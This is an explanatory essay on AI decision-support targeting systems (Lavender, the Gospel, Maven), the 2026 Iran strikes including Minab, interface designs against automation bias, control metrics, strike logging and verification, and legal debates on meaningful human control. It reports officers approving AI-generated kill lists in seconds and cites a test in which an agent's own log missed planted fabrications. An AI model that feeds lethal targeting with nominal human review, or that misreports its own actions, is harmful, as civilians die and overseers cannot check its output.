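Software can influence who dies even when the weapon doesn't choose its own targets. A *decision-support system* is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who formally decides. The weapon may be an ordinary bomb that a pilot releases over a set of coordinates. Jamming is less of a problem for these systems because the person who approves the target usually works at a headquarters. But that person may approve whatever the software proposes without checking it, in which case nobody has judged the target.

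### From data to a nomination

Suppose an army wants to find individual fighters among the residents of a city. With software that scores people, the work might go as follows:

1. The army collects data such as phone records, camera footage and lists of known fighters.
2. Analysts choose examples of fighters for the software to learn from.
3. Engineers train a model that scores every resident by resemblance to those examples.
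4. An officer sets a threshold. Everyone who scores above it becomes a nomination.
5. An analyst examines each nomination and accepts or rejects it.
6. Other staff locate the person, estimate the harm to civilians and pick a weapon.
7. A commander approves the strike and a crew carries it out.

People exercise judgement at most of these steps, but nobody considers a particular person until step 5. If that review is only a formality, the choices of examples and threshold matter most.

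Loosening the threshold can add many more non-fighters than fighters to the list of people the software names. In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 10,000 are fighters. At a strict threshold, the software names 90 percent of the fighters and 0.1 percent of everyone else, which is 9,000 fighters and 990 other people. At a looser one, it names 95 percent of the fighters and 0.5 percent of everyone else, which is 9,500 fighters and 4,950 other people.

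| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters named | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Civilians named | 990 | 4,950 |
| Share of names that are wrong | 10% | 34% |

The software clears at least 99.5 percent of civilians in both columns, but there are so many more civilians than fighters that even small error rates put many civilians on the list. Lowering the threshold adds 4,460 names, almost nine in ten of them civilians.

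### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of such a system is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of them said it had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer, B., said 37,000 was the peak and that the number depended on where the army set the threshold.

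According to the officers, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, officers were to treat a name on the list much like an order. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

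Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It sometimes accepted more than 100 for a senior commander. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man had come home, so the bombs often fell while his family was there.

The army learned from the sample check roughly how many names were wrong, but not which ones. Checking for a man's voice did little to identify them, because the errors officers described could all involve men. They came from phones passed to a son or brother, from shared names, and from police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. The 90 percent figure also applied only to the threshold at the time of the check, and B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets.

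The officers defended the short review as a necessity. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts would need 46 eight-hour days, which is a lot of work but possible for an army at war. One officer effectively acknowledged this by arguing that junior militants were not worth the manpower.

The Gospel marks buildings that the Israeli army says militants use. Its existence is not in dispute. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said the Gospel helped it identify targets rapidly while reducing civilian casualties, and that critics said this was unproven.

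### What Israel denies

Israel's military rejects the account of Lavender. In its statement, printed in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it calls the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It says its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and staff to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, without fixed allowances for whole categories of target.

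Both accounts could be partly true, because officers can spend 20 seconds on a target and still satisfy a written duty to verify it if nobody defines what verifying involves. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. In footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, an Israeli officer who led an AI unit described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants and said the army had used it in 2021. Israel may have stopped using that software, but the statement doesn't mention that the army ever had it.

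Other reporting supports parts of the officers' account. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 people, found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on approximations and faulty data. The Conversation repeats an Israeli intelligence officer's remark that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

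The figures for Lavender (20 seconds, 10 percent, 15 to 20 civilians) still come from unnamed officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test such claims unless Israel opens its systems to inspection.

### Maven

The United States publishes more about its own system. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to analyse drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and a person validates the label. The user then selects a target, and an algorithm uses time,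 distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could strike it. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the work done by the Maven Smart System used to take eight or nine separate systems. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and over 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

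Maven mostly flags objects and places, unlike Lavender as the officers described it. It also helps with more of the attack, including choosing the weapon and assessing the damage afterwards.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Much of what is known about AI in the campaign comes from on-the-record statements. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Cooper did not name the tools. JURIST quotes a Palantir executive who called Maven "instrumental" to the American effort. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days,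 or about 340 a day.

News organisations disagree about the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven incorporated before the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, relaying the Washington Post, says that Maven with Claude suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on that coordinates Maven's other parts and recommends no targets itself. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The difference matters little to the operator, who needs to check Maven's proposals whichever component produced them.

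### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children. American investigators preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. A fence was put up between them some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records apparently did not show the change.

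The evidence so far suggests that people were mainly responsible for the deadly school strike in Iran, which critics soon blamed on AI. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the base was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that people reviewed such targets again in the last day or two before a strike.

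Speed may still have contributed. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who say that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform that staff used to develop targets. If this is right, the Minab strike was close to the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode the software's warnings, but they still approved the target without examining it.

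The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026 (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Whether Maven played any part in selecting the building therefore remains unproven, though there is reasonably good evidence for the bad record, the warnings and the school's destruction.

### Does the standard cover advice?

The elements that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026 concern autonomous weapons, and don't seem to cover a bomb dropped on a target that an officer approved. Aurel Sari's reading in EJIL: Talk! makes this boundary less clear. Earlier drafts counted technological components as part of a weapon system only if they were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, since the battery can fire without it. The adopted text uses a looser phrase, weapons and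 components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a candidate target, an analytical program may process the data, and an aircraft may attack, and the machines in these roles may change from hour to hour.

The Chair said that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this and notes that the analytical program might then need its own legal review.

But to fit the characterisation, the whole combination must still be able to attack without an operator's intervention, and any approval, however hasty, seems to count as an intervention. The Chair's draft of July 2024 addressed this by also covering weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 supported that clause as a guard against loopholes and bad-faith readings. The adopted characterisation does not include it.

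The clause had a gap because it covered only input after activation, and an officer approves a name before the aircraft takes off. The approval comes after activation only if the whole network is the weapon system and was already running. The table shows how the wording would apply to three arrangements, though these results are inferences.

| Arrangement | Wording of 2026 | With the 2024 clause on nominal input |
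|---|---|---|
| An analyst studies the evidence for a nomination, then a pilot bombs the target | Outside | Outside |
| An officer approves a name in 20 seconds, then a pilot bombs the target | Probably outside | Inside only if the network counts as the weapon |
| The software sends its list straight to munitions that find and attack the targets | Inside | Inside |

A software update could move an army from the middle row of the table to the last. Because the classification depends on what a system can do, a network able to attack without approval might count as an autonomous weapon even while officers still approve each target.

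There are good reasons not to stretch the text to cover all advice. Nearly every modern attack uses software, so a broad reading could classify mapping programs as weapons. The Group's measures also fit advice badly, because limits on a munition's search area and duration do nothing about a wrong entry in a database. Existing law already applies, too. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that argument applies whether a person or a program put the school on the list.

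The idea of meaningful human control applies to Lavender even if the negotiated text doesn't. Article 36 demanded in 2013 that people know why a system has proposed a particular object, and that demand fits Lavender at least as well as it fits the munition over the town. As the Lieber Institute describes the American position, AI may recommend targets but may not replace the informed judgement that must come before force. In the institute's analysis, Gaza shows how quickly that judgement can become a formality.

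### What control would take

Reviewing a target takes time, and an army can do some of that work well before an attack. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing targets were exceedingly small. But the base at Minab had been on file for years, so analysts could have checked it in peacetime. When a rocket launcher appears without warning, reviewers may have only seconds before the strike. A short review is much harder to justify for a building, or for a man asleep at home.

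Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. Someone who checks Maven's proposal against the stale record it was based on won't find the error. At Minab, public sources would have shown the mistake, and Albergotti notes that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. In Gaza, listening for a man's voice was an independent check of the target's sex, but the doubt was about whether he was a militant.

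Officers need real authority to refuse a target, because an officer who must treat a name as an order can't act on even a well-founded doubt. A junior analyst's refusal is also not enough if commanders can ignore it, as Cohen's sources say commanders ignored the database warnings. Under a simple rule, a warning about old intelligence would suspend the target until someone verifies it again.

Quotas undo all of this. B. described superiors shouting for more targets, which were easiest to supply by lowering the threshold. Under the illustrative figures above, a lower threshold would fill the list with civilians. Commanders can create the same pressure without a formal quota by presenting the number of targets struck as the measure of success. Feldstein thinks American leaders confused speed and scale with victory in Iran, and by July Cooper had reportedly told superiors that the list of targets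 was mostly exhausted.

### Can such tools make attacks more careful?

Supporters of Maven have a serious case that it saves labour. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

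An analyst with an hour for each target would have about two minutes for thought, by Cukor's figures. If software cut the information gathering to ten minutes, the army could give each target 50 minutes of thought, or keep the two minutes and process five times as many targets.

An AI tool could also look for mistakes directly. Albergotti's sources thought a program that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the walls and the separate entrance at Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a second-hand summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since changed Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence and signs of civilian use. However, Maven can't correct the underlying databases, and its flags help only if someone acts on them.

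B. defended Lavender, trusting a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But people in the same army and the same war chose the examples and thresholds behind the program's scores, so their anger could affect the scores too.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. He thinks the main danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the choice. That check may be impossible at present. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, asked about a February 2024 American strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson answered that the US has "no way of knowing"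 whether it used AI in particular strikes. Without that information, nobody can compare the errors in strikes that used these tools with those in strikes that didn't.

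## Designing, measuring and recording human control

If an army's records don't show whether it used AI in a strike, it can't tell whether anyone checked the software's proposal. Better records would help, but the operator also needs a fair chance to judge the target, and that depends largely on what the screen shows and when.

### Screens that slow agreement down

Suppose an operator has to approve each strike by the munition over the town, and the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank. Designers can make it harder to agree without thinking:

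- The screen shows rival interpretations, such as "tank 70%, tractor 25%", instead of a single label.
- The operator says what the vehicle is before the software's label appears.
- The operator confirms the target from a source that the software did not use.
- The "approve" button stays inactive for a minimum time.
- If the operator does nothing, the munition doesn't attack.

Several of these are *cognitive forcing functions*, features that interrupt quick agreement so that people reason about the case. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

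In the main experiment on cognitive forcing functions, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Other groups had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and revise it afterwards.

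| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, a fairly large effect (*d* = 0.66, or two thirds of a standard deviation). But people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made participants less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent.

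That trade has no benefit when people choose food, but it could be well worth making when they approve strikes, because missing a target usually does less harm than striking the wrong one. This does not hold for a crew under missile attack.

Participants found the forcing versions more complex but not more mentally demanding. Those who liked or trusted their version more tended to perform worse, so an army shouldn't choose an interface by asking operators which one they prefer. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether a wait works as well as deciding first. At the pace of the Iran campaign, a 30-second wait would have added about 170 minutes a day to the work of American staff, spread across everyone who reviewed targets. It is also longer than a ship's crew has to respond to a fast missile.

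Requiring a second source is harder to test. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) suggests that an interface might make users check through other sources that no civilians are near a target before approving an attack. After Minab, such a rule would also have to require that those sources be independent of the first.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a paper for Sharkey's committee, would address default approval by requiring an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" to start an attack, and a separate one to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity. It would have guns that stop incoming missiles wait for a human decision until safety compels an automatic response. Against the slower missile described earlier, a crew would have more than a minute to decide before the gun fired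 by itself.

### What explanations do to judgement

Explaining a recommendation seems a gentler way to help people check it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, with a task closer to military work. In each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. An aid recommended one of them and was right 75 percent of the time. In half the missions, the screen also showed how the aid had reached its recommendation.

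Among students who saw no confidence labels, these explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 85 to 91 percent (*d* = 0.70). Students also decided about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower, at 4.31 out of 10 instead of 4.56. But the explanations barely changed how often students rejected wrong advice (73 percent with them, 72 percent without), even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. For example, if the aid had left out the weather, its chart had no weather symbol.

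About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. This had no net effect on accuracy. Students rejected 74 percent of the wrong advice given with lower confidence, but only 64 percent of the wrong advice given with high confidence. Showing uncertainty therefore helps only if the software is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The US Air Force's experimental targeting software stayed confident when it was mostly wrong, which would have made its users less likely to reject its mistakes.

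Two newer experiments are also discouraging about explanations:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more, largely on the wrong ones, and left accuracy unchanged.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations added 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points of appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed good advice or overrode bad advice. They did not measurably help people tell the two apart. Splitting the AI's advice by type of data made people override wrong advice less often.

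The splitting result matters for interfaces that show competing interpretations. If a designer displays the camera and radar interpretations separately to expose disagreement, operators might become less willing to overrule either.

Some evidence is more positive. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, includes a study in which more transparent systems made people better at both accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person with an AI did no better than the better of the two alone. Feedback may partly explain why results vary. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same literature and finds that explanations went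 with better teamwork where participants learned the outcome of their decisions, and with worse teamwork where they didn't. This is a correlation across studies, but it suggests that explanations could make decisions worse when operators never learn who was in the building they struck.

Time pressure can keep people from using an AI's explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven health professionals assigned simulated patients to scarce hospital beds with an AI adviser. They hardly used its explanations, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Many changed their decision when the adviser disagreed because they assumed it represented other doctors, but its advice came from ten people without medical expertise.

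Designers could instead give operators the information without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found signs that people then examined the information more closely, but extra information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. Delaying the recommendation until the operator has formed a view looks more promising than explaining it or withholding it altogether, though none of these experiments involved approving a strike.

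### Indicators and how they mislead

An army that installs such features still has to test whether they work. *Time per decision* is easy to collect, and 20 seconds per name was damning evidence about Lavender, but a long time proves little about the quality of a decision. In the language-model experiment, the most persuasive explanations made people much slower without making them more accurate, while Tatasciore's students decided faster and better with explanations. If commanders set a minimum time, reviewers can also wait it out without examining the file.

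Anyone can fake a *rejection rate* just as easily by refusing every tenth target. Raees and Papangelis (2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*) reviewed 22 studies and argue that agreement with an AI is little evidence of a person's judgement unless researchers separate the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice. Twenty of the studies used novices, so even the better measures have rarely been tested on experts.

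*Planted false targets* provide the missing answers, because the testers know which proposals are wrong. With *c* and *r* as in the earlier calculation of error rates (the shares of wrong and of correct proposals that a reviewer rejects), a simple measure of judgement is:

discrimination = *c* − *r*

A reviewer who rejects one target in five at random scores 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and a reviewer who approves every target also scores 0. In Tatasciore's study, students who saw no confidence labels scored 0.57 without explanations and 0.64 with explanations.

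The number of planted targets has to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 68 and 99 percent, while catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to between 82 and 95. Crude fakes inflate the catch rate because they are easy to spot, and reviewers may warn each other when a test is under way. Planting many fakes also raises the rate, because people notice frequent signals more reliably than rare ones. A planted target in a live system might lead to a real strike if the safeguard failed. Replaying old cases in a simulator avoids that danger, but the reviewers then know that nobody will die.

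Testers can also show operators a scene and ask them to predict what the munition would do. If the munition ignores 999 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles, an operator who always answers "it will ignore the vehicle" will be right 99.9 percent of the time without understanding the munition. The test therefore needs many scenes in which the munition fails. Even a perfect score shows only that the operator knows the munition's faults, which the operator may be unable to correct.

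People's own sense of control is the least reliable indicator of how much they have. The health professionals in the triage study reported adequate control while changing their decisions to match a poor adviser. Tiredness also distorts self-assessment. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, tired participants in a simulated search for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms. Van der Waa and colleagues do include experienced control as one of three measurable components of meaningful human control, along with whether the team's behaviour complies with ethical guidelines and whether it matches the person's moral values.

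### One number for control

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, combine several indicators into a single score. They designed it for cyber weapons that states use, but its parts would fit a munition. Assessors give each part a mark from 0 to 1, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

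Nayak and colleagues give override the most weight because they regard the ability to abort as a main difference between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy, though they call the weights illustrative. "Time" is the interval between the moment people can see an action and the moment it becomes irreversible.

The weakness of a sum is that strong parts hide a missing one. A weapon with full marks for everything else and no time to intervene scores 0.90. Its override is then useless, although it earned the full 0.30. Whether 0.90 is enough depends on a pass mark:

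pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1 ÷ *R*)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The weapon passes if π is 0.85, which gives a pass mark of 0.875, but fails if the target is certainly civilian (π is 1), which raises the pass mark to 0.98.

Nayak and colleagues noticed the problem, and a footnote in their paper requires a separate check of each part. With π at 0.85, override needs about 0.93 and every other part needs at least 0.85, so the weapon with no time fails. But the treaty clause they propose tests only the total. Under that clause, a state that fielded this weapon could meet one of the two conditions for escaping responsibility. The other condition is that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters.

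Other ways of combining the marks avoid this. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a proposal for military AI agents, sets the quality of control equal to the weakest of six measures. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), about business software, multiplies the parts instead. In its worked example, an organisation with no human oversight still scores 0.675 on an averaged scale and 0 on the multiplied one. Applied to Nayak's five parts, the rules rank weapons very differently:

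| Weapon | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks, but 0 for time | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Full marks, but 0.1 for time | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 for every part | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The weakest-part rule seems closest to what people mean by control, but a ship's automatic gun would fail it because the crew has only two seconds to act. Someone who thinks the officer controls the gun by switching it on would reject that result. Choosing a rule therefore means taking a side on whether activation counts as control.

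The pass mark also allows a weapon to qualify for use against wholly civilian targets. The threshold for such targets is 0.98, and a weapon with perfect marks scores 1.0, but no degree of control makes it lawful to attack a hospital's patients.

The scoring is more reliable for bad systems than for good ones. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven past cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, all far below the pass mark. Their one compliant example, an imaginary defensive system, scored 0.91. When a language model scored the same cases in three separate runs, the eleven operations failed again, but the imaginary system also failed, with scores of only 0.80 to 0.82.

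None of the five parts measures whether anyone uses the override. Holland Michel warns against control that amounts to "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". The Patriot crews of 2003 would have scored well on their ability to refuse.

### What a log has to hold

To reconstruct a decision, investigators need to know what the operator could have known at the time. Gubrud and Altmann would record the video and data that the console presented, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. Software that proposes targets calls for some additions:

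- what the software proposed, with its score, the threshold and the software version
- which other sources the operator opened, and for how long
- any warnings, and who dismissed them
- the limits on area, time and number of attacks, and whether the radio link was working
- what the weapon hit, once someone has found out

With these entries, an investigator could distinguish an operator who ignored a warning from one who never received it. Investigators could also have used the list to answer Airwars' question about the strike in Iraq.

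The munition over the town receives no human command at the moment of attack, so the log has to centre on the launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design for such cases, using a fictional rescue drone as an example. People sign a mission plan, an onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against it, and the drone's authority lapses at set limits while it is out of contact. The drone transfers its records when it reconnects, but a munition can't do this after it has exploded.

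### Checking control without seeing secrets

Other states will want proof. Inspecting a drone beforehand can't provide it, because the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and its owner can load different software after the inspectors leave. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking afterwards. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, sets out an updated version:

1. The state keeps the full record of each attack in its own custody.
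2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, computes a *hash* of the record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and nobody can work back from it to the record. The box stores the hash with the time.
3. The console sends this code to a second box on the weapon, which also logs the moment of firing. The command has to come before the shot.
4. An international organisation collects the codes, which reveal nothing about tactics.
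5. Months later, it picks attacks at random or in response to a complaint, asks for the records and computes the hashes again. If they match, nobody has changed the records since the attack.

Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. This would add little burden, since armed forces already routinely record remote attacks.

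A matching hash proves that a record is unaltered, but the record may still be incomplete or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test on software agents in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A sealed log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The box on the weapon offers the same kind of independent check if it detects the shot with its own sensor. It wouldn't expose a drone that carries no box, but inspectors might find some of those drones by comparing the number of munitions an army has used with the number of records.

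Altmann leaves open the problems of cheating and of weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. He proposes that these weapons send their data to the control station before they are destroyed, but jamming tends to cut the link just before impact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, so methods for monitoring AI in data centres are little help here.

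The scheme verifies only that a person gave a command. An officer who approved a name in 20 seconds would pass if their hands were on the controls and the time stamps were in the right order. The underlying record would show how long the officer took and what was on the screen, so inspectors could also judge the quality of the review if states agreed on what counts as adequate.

### What the UN drafts ask for

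The negotiated texts contain little of this. The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts was fairly specific about training, which should teach personnel what a weapon can and can't do in the expected circumstances. But it named no measures against automation bias, so an army could meet the training request with a warning label, which didn't reduce the bias in Skitka's students. The draft's request for "understandable" interfaces has the same weakness, because the health professionals barely read the explanations during the task, though they found them useful when they looked back.

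The duty to investigate is stronger. States "must", rather than "should", have effective internal mechanisms for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. But "internal" means the army examines itself, and the draft does not require a log. The operational logs the Utrecht delegation proposed in September 2026 would have partly filled this gap. Without logs, investigators have to rely on what operators recall, and the pilots in Mosier's study remembered cues that had never appeared.

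## Whether the standard is coherent, and its use beyond weapons

Better screens and logs help an army meet a standard only if people can agree on what the standard is. Critics of meaningful human control object that the phrase is too vague to apply, that the standard repeats existing law, that every reading of it is too strict or too loose, and that it protects human judgement that may be worse than a machine's.

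### Too vague to apply

Holland Michel blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in Geneva. The objection runs as follows:

1. A rule about weapons should lead different people to the same verdict on the same weapon, at least in ordinary cases.
2. Some people who use the phrase mean that a person must keep a hand on the trigger. Others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting software during development.
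3. Nothing in the phrase shows which of them is right.
4. So the phrase can't work as a rule.

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, similarly criticizes policy proposals that rely on "meaningful" control or "appropriate" judgment to reduce risk, on the grounds that people can control AI in various ways. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where Davidovic works, policymakers need to sort human involvement by its purpose, its type and its target.

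The second premise is true, but the first is too demanding. As UNIDIR observed, the law already relies on other undefined terms. Drivers know roughly what "due care" means because courts have applied it to thousands of accidents. Courts seldom rule on attacks in war, however, so the content of "meaningful" must come from elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote the ESIL commentary on the "empty box", would supply it by working out what law and morality require a person to do.

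Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, partly defended the term's vagueness in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). An open phrase can attract wide support and lets states settle the details later. But a state may adopt a reading that protects civilians less than existing law does. Crootof therefore wanted the principles of IHL to set a floor for any reading.

The legal minimum rules out counting any officer's signature as control, because the law requires an officer who signs for the munition over the town to ask whether civilians are there. But it doesn't decide between Article 36, which calls for a judgement on each vehicle, and the United States, which accepts one at launch, since both say that IHL supports them.

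### Nothing the law doesn't already require

If the law provides the floor, a sceptic can ask what the standard adds to it:

1. IHL already forbids attacks that violate distinction, proportionality or precautions.
2. Commanders may not use a weapon if they control it too little to apply those rules.
3. An attack without meaningful control is therefore either unlawful already or complies with every rule, in which case nobody has a reason to forbid it.
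4. So the standard adds nothing.

One reply is that a specific rule can be useful even if a general one already covers the case. A ban on dangerous driving covers someone who speeds past a school, but countries still set speed limits because a number is easier to obey and enforce. Similarly, a time limit on a munition's search is easier to obey and enforce than a general duty to take precautions. This reply supports specific measures more than it supports the phrase "meaningful human control", which contains no numbers.

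The law also has gaps. Nayak and colleagues note that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records disagreement among its experts about whether disabling a system without physical damage counts as an "attack". Many of the protective rules apply only to attacks, so they might not cover software that shut down a hospital's records without a human decision. A requirement of human control could cover such cases.

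The third premise is the weakest, because it assumes that a lawful killing can't be objectionable. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asked whether autonomous weapons can meet the law's requirements, and treated dignity as a further concern. Shany and Shereshevsky's point about soldiers who spare lawful targets also applies to weapons that obey the law. Anyone who accepts these arguments has a reason to want more than legality, but a government can reject them, so the standard is uncontroversial only as long as it spells out existing law.

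### A ban in disguise, or a licence for almost anything

The next objection is a dilemma:

1. Either a person must judge each attack as it happens, or a judgement made beforehand can be enough.
2. If each attack needs its own judgement, armies must give up guns that stop incoming missiles, and tanks must give up the systems that shoot down rockets fired at them. These have to act before a person could.
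3. If a judgement made beforehand is enough, almost any launch qualifies, because somebody always chose the weapon, the place and the time.
4. So no reading separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

Wood (2026), a philosopher in Hamburg, develops the strict side of the dilemma, calling the demand for control over individual attacks a "ban in disguise". Wood argues that this demand could also rule out ordinary weapons that split into several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which the warheads will disperse. The law uses "attack" more broadly, and the term can cover a larger operation.

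Wood therefore accepts judgements made beforehand. For Wood, the important stage is the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. People can narrow the possible outcomes through the hardware as well as the software. For example, a drone with one grenade can't bring down a tall building.

Wood uses the example of a smart thermostat to argue that people can control a system that doesn't respond to moral reasons, contrary to the tracking condition. The thermostat keeps an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater and the thermostat cools the room, although a visitor has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. Wood says that the owner controlled the thermostat but forgot about the visitor.

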